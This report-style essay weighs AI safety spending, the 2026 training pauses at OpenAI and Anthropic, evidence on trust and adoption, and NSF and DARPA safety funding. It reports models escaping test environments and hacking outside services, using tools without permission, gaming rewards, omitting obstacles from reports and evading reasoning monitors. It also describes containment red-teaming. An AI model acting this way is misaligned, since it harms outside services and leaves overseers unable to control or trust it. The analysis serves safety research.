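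None of these models determines how much society as a whole should spend. The economist Charles Jones addressed this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) and concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. US agencies value preventing one expected death at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head.

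It is harder to estimate how much risk the money would remove. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American roughly $9,000. If it lowered the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit would be worth $10,000 per person and the spending would just pay for itself, but half that reduction would not be enough. The case for a large budget therefore depends, like Gan's models, on the productivity of safety research, which has not been measured.

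Jones ends by asking whether a tax on the chips used for AI should pay for safety research. Such a tax would raise money for safety and slow capability research, but it would also make computing more expensive for customers and for safety researchers, who use the same chips.

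## Whether safety work slows the release and adoption of AI

Testing a model and building safeguards take time, and so does recovering from a failure that better safeguards might have prevented. AI developers spent a lot of time on both in 2026. The interruptions with known dates lasted days or weeks, and most stopped only part of a company's research. The effect on adoption is less clear, because the same safeguard can make a system easier to trust and more annoying to use.

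### Three effects on timing

Developers spend time on testing, safety training and safeguards before a release. After a failure, they lose time finding the cause and fixing it. Once a system is available, safety work can speed up adoption by giving people reasons to trust the system, or slow adoption by blocking things they want to do.

Work before a release can pay for itself in time. Suppose it takes *w* weeks and lowers the probability of a serious failure from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and a failure would hold up the release by *L* weeks. Then

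Expected change in release date = *w* − (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

For example, two weeks of extra work on a test environment might lower the chance that a model escapes from 50% to 10%. If an escape would delay the release by six weeks, the expected change is 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.4 weeks, so the model comes out about three days earlier on average. If the work lowered the chance only to 40%, the model would come out 1.4 weeks later on average.

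The formula leaves out harm to outsiders, which is the main reason to do safety work. It also counts recovery time as a delay caused by failure. A critic might say safety caused the delay, since a reckless developer would carry on training the day after an incident. Both descriptions are correct, depending on the baseline. A two-week pause is a delay caused by safety when compared with ignoring the incident, but a delay caused by the lack of earlier safety work when compared with preventing it.

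These effects are hard to measure because nobody observes when the same model would have come out without the safety work. Sam Altman said that OpenAI needed "some extra time" to meet the safety and alignment standards for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. He made a similar remark in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. He didn't give a number of weeks in either remark. A company also has a reason to blame safety for a delay when the product wasn't ready, because doing so makes it look cautious rather than late.

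### What developers stopped in 2026

The table lists the main interruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Case | What stopped | How long | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Over by 18 August |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | One large reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
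| GPT-6 Astra | Parts of its development and release | Several weeks | Released on 3 September, with limits on cybersecurity work |
| OpenAI, September pause | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Over since 1 October, but training has no internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Its planned October release | Permanently | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
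| Anthropic, cyber evaluations | Outside tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones | Not stated | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, training environments | Higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August |

The summer pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed these jobs one by one before letting them resume.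 The company wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no figures that would let an outsider check this.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, because of the model's cyber capabilities. On 7 August the company said Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

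OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. Defenders could use the released version to review and patch code, but it refused to write working demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw. OpenAI at first reserved the advanced functions for a small group of testers. It therefore delayed the released version by a few weeks and wider access to the advanced functions by longer.

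The September pause was shorter than the summer one but broader. A model in training had used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It resumed work on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During those three weeks, outsiders counting the days since the pause began would have overestimated its length.

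Anthropic's interruptions followed incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered them as the counterpart to OpenAI's pause. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an outside commentary, judges that Anthropic's training pause was smaller than OpenAI's. That judgement is hard to check because neither company has published how much computing capacity stood idle.

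Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, but his remark doesn't establish how much time Meta lost. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

### Planned work and responses to incidents

Companies spent some of this time on work they had planned before anything went badly wrong, and some on repairs. The difference affects forecasts because the planned work will recur with every model, while the time spent on repairs will depend on how often things fail.

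Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains the best examples of early work. In February 2026 the company noticed that its model Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. The model wrote notes to an imagined reviewer in its code and added excessive disclaimers to collect a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and restarted from an earlier version. It probably lost less than three days of useful progress, since the model had spent part of that time learning to cheat.

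In April Anthropic froze all changes to the environments it used for reinforcement learning and rebuilt the system that ran them. This took about a month. Its staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could exploit, and returned them to use only after repairs. The month is a poor estimate of how much the next model was delayed, because the freeze applied to changes to the environments, not to training.

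The same spring, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped building most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If the engineers spent an average of two months on this work, it took about 25 engineer-years from product development. These changes do not appear as a pause in any public record of model releases.

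It's difficult to know how much recovery time this work saved. To see what would have happened without the clean-up, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments with known flaws. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while several of the company's released models did nothing as severe. This is good evidence that flawed training can cause serious failures. But the experiment concentrated the flaws on purpose, so the probability of a failure in an ordinary training run without the clean-up, *p*₀ in the formula, remains unknown.

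Early safety work does not always prevent failures. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no sign of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

OpenAI's experience is similarly mixed. Based on tests it ran afterwards, the company believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The models involved ran without those safeguards because OpenAI expected the closed test environment to contain them. If the company is right, using the safeguards would have saved at least two weeks of training. But they would also have made the models useless for measuring how well they could hack, because the models would have refused to try. Better containment was more practical, but OpenAI's first attempt didn't fully work.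 After July it cut the number of connections to the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging, and another model got out in September.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still offered limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired these and cut off all internet access during frontier training. The 11-day pause therefore led to repairs that might prevent later pauses, a benefit that a count of lost days does not include. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the fixes.

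OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, rather than repairing the model or merely delaying it, after tests found problems with its honesty and permissions, which is how tests before release should work. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle. That persistence sometimes led it to try tools it had no permission to use. OpenAI may still use the base of the model for further training, so the work that went into it may not all be wasted.

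### What the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra achieved

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most useful case for measuring a delay because OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement came out on 17 November. Customers therefore waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an update, depending on the intended day in October.

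Even this measure of the delay is approximate. GPT-6.2 Astra is a different model, and OpenAI might have released something like it in November anyway. In that case customers missed an intermediate version but didn't get the next one any later. The September pause also overlapped with the final weeks before the planned release, so customers might have waited some of that time even if GPT-6.1 had passed every test.

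The new model's safety documentation suggests that the extra weeks brought OpenAI roughly back to where it had been in September. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

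thezvi argues that level scores amount to losing ground, because more capable models pose harder problems and are more likely to recognise a test. This seems right as far as it goes, but the comparison for judging the delay is with GPT-6.1, and the quoted results compare the new model only with GPT-6. OpenAI may have repaired a serious fault without improving on the version its customers already had.

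### How much progress the delays cost

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, a two-week pause costs

15 × 14/365 ≈ 0.6 points

The 11 days in September come to about 0.5 points. If OpenAI would otherwise have started its largest run in mid-July, the hold until 28 August delayed it by about six weeks, or 1.8 points. The wait for a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra comes to between 0.7 and 1.9 points. These delays overlap, so adding the figures would count some time twice.

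Each figure overestimates the training time lost because it assumes that all progress stopped. Other research continued during the summer pause, and a company can use idle chips for something else. But the figures leave out other disruption, such as the time needed to restart work. If engineers spend two weeks on security and then need another two to get their experiments running again, the research has lost four weeks. OpenAI's phrase about great cost may refer to this kind of disruption.

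The index provides a rough check. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of 17 points in just under 13 months, or about 16 a year. Astra therefore arrived slightly ahead of the trend despite its delays. If it had come out four weeks earlier, the rate would have been about 17 points a year. Epoch's estimates of the trend also differ by a point a year depending on the period, so a four-week delay would be hard to detect from one release.

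The months after the pauses are even less informative. Three months of ordinary progress would add less than 4 points, and a two-week delay would reduce that gain by 0.6 points. Epoch's scores for one older model have differed by 0.4 points between editions. The effect of a delayed training run may also not appear until a model is released months later. An unchanged trend would therefore rule out a large slowdown but not a loss of a few weeks.

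Permanent safeguards can slow AI developers as much as a short pause. OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% overhead only to the activity it covers, such as reinforcement learning and evaluations in which capable models use tools, so the overhead on the company's total computing is less than 20%.

Suppose monitored activity accounts for 30% of research computing. Monitoring then raises the cost of research computing by 6%, and a fixed budget buys 1/1.06, or 94%, as much research computing as before. If the speed of progress varies with the square root of research compute, as Gan assumes, progress slows by about 3%. Over a year, the loss is 0.4 index points, not much less than the loss from the two-week pause.

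The ban on internet access during training may hold back capabilities more, because a model that will browse websites for its users could learn less from practising on copies than on the live sites. OpenAI intends to keep the ban until it considers its safeguards adequate, and has set no date for lifting it.

### What developers' policies reveal about the cost

Developers know more than outsiders about how much a pause would set them back, and their policies give some evidence of what they believe. Anthropic used to promise to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. In February 2026 it removed this unconditional pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Under the new version, whether Anthropic pauses depends partly on how far it is ahead of its competitors. The company argued that the world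 could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on.

Anthropic dropped its promise of an open-ended pause, which a company that expected safety work to save time overall would have had little reason to do. The change therefore suggests that Anthropic thought such a pause would put it at a real disadvantage, at least if it had to pause alone. It still accepted some interruptions. The freeze on environments in April and the summer pauses all came after the change, and Anthropic made them without waiting for its rivals.

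In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do without losing any speed relative to its competitors.

In August, Anthropic had distinguished pacing within a company from pacing across the field. The first means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, and the second means agreed procedures that stop competitors from undercutting each other. Both definitions assume that safety and speed sometimes conflict. If better safety work always led to earlier releases, developers would need no agreement, because each would do the work for its own benefit.

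A public appeal is weaker evidence than a decision that requires a sacrifice, though. Slowing the whole industry could protect a leading company from rivals catching up, and a reputation for caution may help with customers or regulators. Anthropic's move of 150 engineers off product work is harder to explain as publicity, since the company made it months before describing it. OpenAI's decision not to release a finished model is also better evidence than its statements about its willingness to slow down. Even so, both companies may have been worried about selling a bad product rather than about safety.

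### Whether safeguards encourage people to use AI

People may be slow to adopt an AI system they don't trust, even if it is released on time. Funders who expect safety research to speed up adoption are relying on this link between trust and adoption. Most of the evidence on it comes from surveys, which record what people say about their choices.

People often use AI they say they don't trust. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. About 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. More developers distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%), and trust had fallen over the year.

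Trust may still matter despite these results. Somebody may use a chatbot to draft an email but refuse to let it handle a company's accounts. Distrust could therefore reduce how much people rely on AI without reducing the number who use it, and a survey that counts users wouldn't detect that reduction. A programmer who checks every line a tool writes also counts as a user, but saves less time than one who can safely skip the checking.

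Firms that don't use AI may be held back more by seeing no use for it than by distrust. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) analysed a US Census Bureau survey of businesses, in which most firms with no plans to use AI said it didn't apply to what they did. The survey predates the agents of 2026, which can do many more kinds of work, so the answers may have changed. Stated reasons are also unreliable. A manager who says AI doesn't apply may never have looked into it, and one who cites security may be avoiding a reorganisation.

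Experiments that record people's choices provide stronger evidence. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people making forecasts for money to choose between relying on a statistical model and relying on a human forecaster. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Visible errors can therefore put people off a system that would help them. The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

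These experiments give some support to the idea that reliability and human control increase use. But they involved simple forecasts, and participants did not have to decide whether to install or pay for anything. The experiments also tested the effects of errors and control, not of assurance such as a certificate from an independent auditor. Many people say in surveys that independent checks would make them more willing to trust AI, but they do not have to act on their answers. A better test would offer the same system to similar firms, audited for some and unaudited for others, and measure how many use it for important work a year later.

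Safeguards can also reduce use directly. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Some affected tasks would have no obvious connection to security, and long-running agents could also trigger the checks. A ChatGPT user might have to review an action before the agent continued, while a task running through the company's programming interface would stop.

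Long tasks suffer more because they give a monitor more opportunities to make a mistake. If a monitor wrongly stops an agent at one step in a thousand, independently each time, a task of 10 steps gets through 99% of the time. For a task of 500 steps the probability is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

so the monitor would interrupt about two in five long tasks for no good reason. These numbers are invented, but they explain why a false-alarm rate that hardly matters for a chatbot can make an agent impractical.

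Developers can make safeguards less disruptive as they learn from use. IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, describes an earlier case in which OpenAI restored limited access to a model inside the company under new controls. OpenAI made the first version of the controls deliberately conservative, then adjusted it to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. A safeguard may therefore disrupt use less over time than it does at first.

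OpenAI's marketing suggests that it expects dependability to sell. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra, it advertised documents and spreadsheets that follow the user's directions more closely. But things like price or the effort of switching can keep users from adopting a safer model, just as they can with a better one. The net effect of safety work on adoption probably varies with the use, since the extensive checks that a hospital may require could lead a security researcher to reject the same system.

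### Evidence from medical devices

Medical devices are a useful comparison because, since the 1970s, American companies have had to show that high-risk devices are safe and effective before selling them. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Stern (2017) compared how long the US Food and Drug Administration took to approve the first high-risk device of a new type with how long it took to approve later devices of the same type.

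The pioneers waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than their followers. By a rough calculation, a delay that long adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small companies were also less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they found it harder to pay for the wait.

Stern found that approval times had little to do with how technically new a device was, which gives little support to the idea that the delay arises because regulators take longer over unfamiliar technology. Approval became faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines for testing that kind of device. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from uncertainty about what evidence the regulator would accept, which clear standards reduced. The study was not a randomised experiment, so other changes around the time the guidelines appeared could explain part of the improvement.

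The figure of 7.2 months is not a good estimate for AI. At 15 points a year, a delay that long would amount to 9 points on Epoch's index, many times the loss from any pause in 2026. The companies that paused in 2026 decided for themselves when to restart, whereas a device maker has to wait for a regulator. AI developers also release new models every few months, and they can change a model after release much more easily than a device maker can change a device inside a patient's body.

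The finding about guidelines probably carries over to AI better. OpenAI and Anthropic both had research on hold for part of 2026 while they worked out what counts as a secure test environment. Anthropic has since written a list of practices for outside evaluators, which covers isolation from the internet, checks before a test begins and monitoring during it. A company that starts with such a list could avoid some of that delay. This works only if the tests measure the danger they are meant to measure, which is harder to achieve for AI than for most devices because an AI model may recognise that it is being tested.

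## How United States science agencies describe and fund the two aims

A science agency affects the balance between AI safety and capability mainly by choosing which research to fund, since it cannot pause a training run or hold back a product. Its selection rules are therefore better evidence of what it believes than its press releases. In 2023 NSF announced grants to help advances in AI "go hand in hand with user safety", but it based the rules for those grants on the assumption that AI would not become safe on its own as it improved.

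### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In its call for proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF asked universities and non-profit organisations for research on systems with machine-learning components, such as driverless cars or medical software. Two philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, were partners. The plan was to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

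NSF began the call by stating that safety takes more than better accuracy, efficiency and scalability. It wanted systems that withstand extreme events, and monitors that detect unsafe behaviour. It was also concerned about silent failures, such as a system that reports unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions or competently achieves an objective nobody intended. The programme's stated scope therefore included harm from capable systems as well as from those that perform badly.

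NSF ruled out four kinds of proposal:

- applications of existing methods that ignored safety characteristics such as robustness and rare events
- research on learning systems that did not also focus on their safety
- research that would raise safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics" unrelated to safety, such as accuracy
- research on securing systems against adversaries

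Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their whole system and list the assumptions about its surroundings under which it would stay safe. They also had to provide techniques for establishing how safe it was and a plan for testing them. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked the required sections. Larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system.

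### What the rule on downstream effects excludes

Three hypothetical proposals for a driverless car show how the rule works. The first would raise the car's accuracy at recognising road users from 98% to 99%. This would probably prevent accidents, but NSF could reject the proposal because the safety gain comes from ordinary accuracy. The second would teach the car to notice conditions unlike its training data and slow down, and it would qualify. The third would add a monitor that makes the car dependable enough for its maker to remove the human safety driver and expand to ten more cities. It would also qualify, though it might make the car more useful than the first would.

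The rule therefore depends on how a project makes a system safer and does not limit how much more capable the project makes it. It is a weaker filter than the test for safetywashing or Hendrycks and Mazeika's request that researchers also measure the effect on general capabilities. NSF's six requirements for every proposal did not include estimating capability gains. This omission is reasonable for a power-grid controller, since a more capable one is unlikely to escape human control, but it matters more for methods that would also improve large language models.

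The wording is also open to interpretation. An applicant could argue that accuracy at recognising pedestrians is itself a safety metric, or that better accuracy is only a secondary route to safety in the project. Reviewers would have to decide, so the rule's strictness depends on them. Still, the rule stopped applicants from qualifying just by claiming that better systems fail less often, which is the claim critics most often accuse safety researchers of making.

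### The rule and the funded projects

NSF announced 11 projects in the first round, worth $10.9 million in total, slightly more than a year's share of the $20 million plan. The average grant was about $990,000, so at least three projects must have been larger ones if NSF kept to its limits. If NSF also kept to the plan, $9.1 million remained for proposals submitted by the second deadline, in January 2024.

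NSF's announcement describes each project in a sentence or two, so readers can tell what the researchers set out to do but not how much their work advanced AI capabilities.

A University of Wisconsin-Madison project fits the rule easily. Its researchers planned to develop algorithms for anomaly detection, which means identifying data unlike what a system normally receives. Anomaly detection rates well by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard. A Princeton project on monitoring robots also fits. If a separate program monitors a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something dangerous, people are safer even though the robot is no more skilled.

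Researchers in Illinois and South Carolina proposed a system that lets autonomous machines learn and adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles. Their aim was more mixed, because a robot that can handle an unknown obstacle is safer but can also do more jobs. The project fits the rule because the researchers promise guarantees about safe learning in its title, and the rule allows capability gains that come with such guarantees.

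Researchers on a project by the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley go furthest in admitting a conflict between the two aims. They wanted "principled tradeoffs" between risks to safety and actively collecting data. A system in an unfamiliar place has to try things in order to learn, which can be dangerous.

Take an invented delivery drone that crashes on one flight in 1,000. It could spend 20 flights practising difficult manoeuvres, each with a 1% chance of a crash, and learn enough to halve its ordinary crash rate. Over *N* flights, the expected number of crashes is

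Without practice: 0.001*N*

With practice: 20 × 0.01 + 0.0005(*N* − 20)

Over 200 flights, practice raises the expected number of crashes from 0.2 to 0.29, but over 1,000 flights it lowers the number from 1 to 0.69. Practice makes a drone safer overall only if it flies more than 380 times, and more dangerous if it flies less. Safety and learning can therefore conflict, and this project studies that trade-off.

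Only two of the 11 projects clearly concern generative AI. A Harvard project sought theoretical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. A team from UCLA and Illinois planned to develop ways to check and enforce limits on what such systems produce. Most of the others dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning in general. The portfolio is good evidence of how NSF chose projects, but the results may therefore not transfer to the frontier language models that dominate arguments about safety and capability.

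### Why protection against attackers was out of scope

A University of Virginia project with "adversarial scenarios" in its title is consistent with the exclusion of adversaries, because its adversary is a testing program rather than someone attacking the car. The testing program searches for rare but realistic situations in which driverless-car software fails, and the researchers then improve the software.

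Safety is harder to separate from security when the same fault can come from an accident or an attack. A medical model trained on corrupted records may give the same wrong diagnosis whether a clerk or a hacker corrupted them. The exclusion may have been a division of labour, since NSF also funds AI security through other programmes.

NSF's programme for the cybersecurity of research computing awarded $896,000 over three years to a team led by Anita Nikolich at the University of Illinois, according to Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (2026). The team will document where scientific models and datasets come from, and train students to find poisoned data. It will also try out a new job at a national supercomputing centre, the AI Assurance Engineer, who will scan models for malicious behaviour and review new AI projects before they start.

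An accident caused by tampering is still an accident to the person it harms. This grant would therefore count as safety spending under a broad definition, but a search for programmes with "safe" in the title would miss it.

### How the official language changed

NSF's director in 2023, Sethuraman Panchanathan, called safety "paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI". When President Biden issued an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI that year, NSF promised "innovation coupled with the right safeguards". Both phrases present safeguards as something people must add to innovation, which is consistent with the rules of the 2023 call.

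The emphasis changed in 2025, when President Trump returned to office and reversed the previous administration's AI policies. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST also reportedly removed the words "AI safety" from its agreements with outside researchers.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. Brian Stone, who was then running NSF, responded in *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* by praising the removal of barriers to innovation. He said the agency would support the plan with new research institutes, infrastructure for language models, computing resources and test beds to evaluate AI systems. He mentioned competitiveness and national security but not safety.

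The Action Plan kept much of the work under other names. It called for a programme, led by the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), to advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". All three are standard topics in AI safety research, so someone who tracked only the word "safety" would have wrongly concluded that the government was abandoning this work, when it was about to expand it.

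The substance changed too. NSF's 2023 announcement was about users, public trust and preventing discrimination, whereas the new programme is about military and intelligence operators. Security, previously excluded, also became a priority. In June 2026 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the federal budget office 30 days to determine whether any grant programmes had money for developers of advanced AI vulnerability detection.

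The terminology changed again in September 2026, when the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) told agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes Trump's reason: "We don’t want to hear artificial because it’s not artificial." According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the order's full text, the change is also an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image.

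For now, the new term covers exactly what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, and agencies don't have to rewrite existing grants. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017) got its present title the day after the order, but it still describes work on testing, standards and good practice. According to NSF's *Super Intelligence* page, the agency has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s. The page's link to super intelligence funding led to a search for "artificial intelligence".

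Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* points out that scientists already use the term for AI that surpasses people at every mental task. The two meanings make public statements on safety hard to compare. In October 2026 NSF announced plans to "harness super intelligence to accelerate discovery", which in the official sense could mean using an ordinary program that sorts telescope images. A future grant for "safe super intelligence" might concern such a program or a system that could escape human control.

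The order also asked Trump's science adviser to propose, within 60 days, a legal definition that reflects what today's advanced systems can do. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, spending totals from before and after the change would not be directly comparable.

### AI Forge

NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge in June 2026, in close collaboration with CAISI. It matches the programme that the Action Plan asked for. University teams will work on 15 research problems, five in each of three areas:

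- Interpretability covers ways for operators to understand, predict and audit a system's behaviour, including failures that appear only after many steps.
- Control means keeping a system within the limits its operators set, and correcting it when it departs from their intentions.
- Adversarial robustness means keeping a system dependable when someone is deliberately trying to corrupt or manipulate it.

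The agencies settled on these problems after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They plan to revise the list every six months.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the report that sets out the problems, discusses trade-offs more openly than NSF's announcements do. It calls for controls that do not make a system worse at its job, but it acknowledges that checking every action in advance could be too slow. One suggestion is to require approval only for high-stakes actions. If each check takes two seconds, an agent that performs 1,000 actions would wait about 33 minutes if every action is checked, but only 100 seconds if 5% are. The other 950 actions would then go ahead without prior approval, so the method works only if someone can tell in advance which actions are dangerous.

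NSF's 2023 rules would have excluded some of this research, including all work on adversarial robustness. One of the interpretability problems is about judging AI-generated science, and DARPA says it also seeks to advance systems that can plan and carry out research. A team working on this problem would probably have qualified in 2023 if it had developed a reliable way to detect errors in AI-written proofs, but it would not have qualified if it had mainly built a better automated scientist and noted that more capable systems make fewer errors.

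Systems that keep learning from new data while in use pose another problem, because attackers could gradually corrupt them through that data. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make the learning process secure. The research may well make these systems safer, but its purpose is to make continual learning usable where officials might otherwise reject it.

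### Who can take part, and what has happened so far

Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the AI Forge forum, which brings together universities, AI companies and government agencies. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the forum's website, each university may submit one short proposal per cycle, and a governing council invites some teams to present their ideas in person or online, then chooses which to fund for 12 months. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their time on the project.

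DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, anticipated several projects a year at $750,000 to $3 million or more each. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, excluding computing costs. Five projects at that cap would total $7.5 million, close to one year's funding for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

By late August 2026 the forum listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. In late October DARPA's *AI Forge* page still described the forum in the future tense, though DARPA may simply not have updated the page. AI Forge has attracted interest, but applications cost the government little and are not yet evidence of progress.

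### The hypothesis about adoption

NSF and DARPA hypothesise that pre-competitive research, whose results all companies can use before they compete to sell products, can lead companies and government agencies to adopt AI sooner. NSF's *AI Forge* page instead calls this idea the "principle" on which the programme rests. People who design a programme around a principle usually take it for granted instead of testing it as researchers would test a hypothesis.

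The hypothesis is plausible for defence agencies. Their officials have to certify a system before anyone relies on it, and may refuse if nobody can show how it will behave. Better evidence could speed up certification, much as medical devices were approved faster after clear testing guidelines came out.

The claim that better interpretability would increase AI adoption is less plausible for industry as a whole, where many firms that do not use AI say they see no use for it. NSF's own priorities also point to other obstacles, including chip prices, which better interpretability would not lower. CPS-VO's *NSF’s AI Agenda Focuses on Collaboration and Reducing Adoption Barriers*, a summary of a report on the agency's plans, mentions scarce chips, high prices and the hidden costs of training staff and integrating new tools.

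Even for defence agencies, a funded project speeds up adoption only if its method works, officials accept its results as evidence, and that evidence settles whatever was holding up the decision. If each of these happened half the time, one project in eight would speed up adoption.

DARPA says it will measure success by new techniques and by a lasting partnership built on shared tools, standards and benchmarks. All of these could exist without any agency adopting AI sooner. In a better test, the organisers would give certifying officials a set of real case files, add the new kind of evidence to a random half of them, and compare how long decisions took with and without it.

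The files should include some systems with known faults, because faster approval is an improvement only if officials still reject the dangerous ones. According to DARPA's report, automated explanations can be fluent but false, which leads people to trust a system too much. If officials who saw the explanations approved both good and bad systems faster, the research would have sped up adoption and made the agency less safe.

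### How the money compares

NSF says it invests over $700 million a year in AI. The table compares this with the agency's safety grants and some of its other recent AI commitments. Three of these commitments come from Stone's statement on the Genesis Mission, a government-wide effort to use AI for scientific discovery.

| Commitment | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All NSF investment in AI | Over $700 million | Each year |
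| Network of 20 automated laboratories | $400 million | Four years |
| Datasets prepared for AI | Up to $100 million | Not stated |
| Scientific data infrastructure | Over $80 million | Not stated |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, planned | $20 million | Two rounds |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round | $10.9 million | Up to four years per project |
| One AI Forge project, first cycle | Up to $1.5 million | One year |
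| VERITAS | $0.9 million | Three years |

The first round of safety grants equals at most 1.6% of one year's AI investment, based on a rate of $700 million a year. The automated laboratories cost an average of $20 million each, as much as the entire planned budget for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

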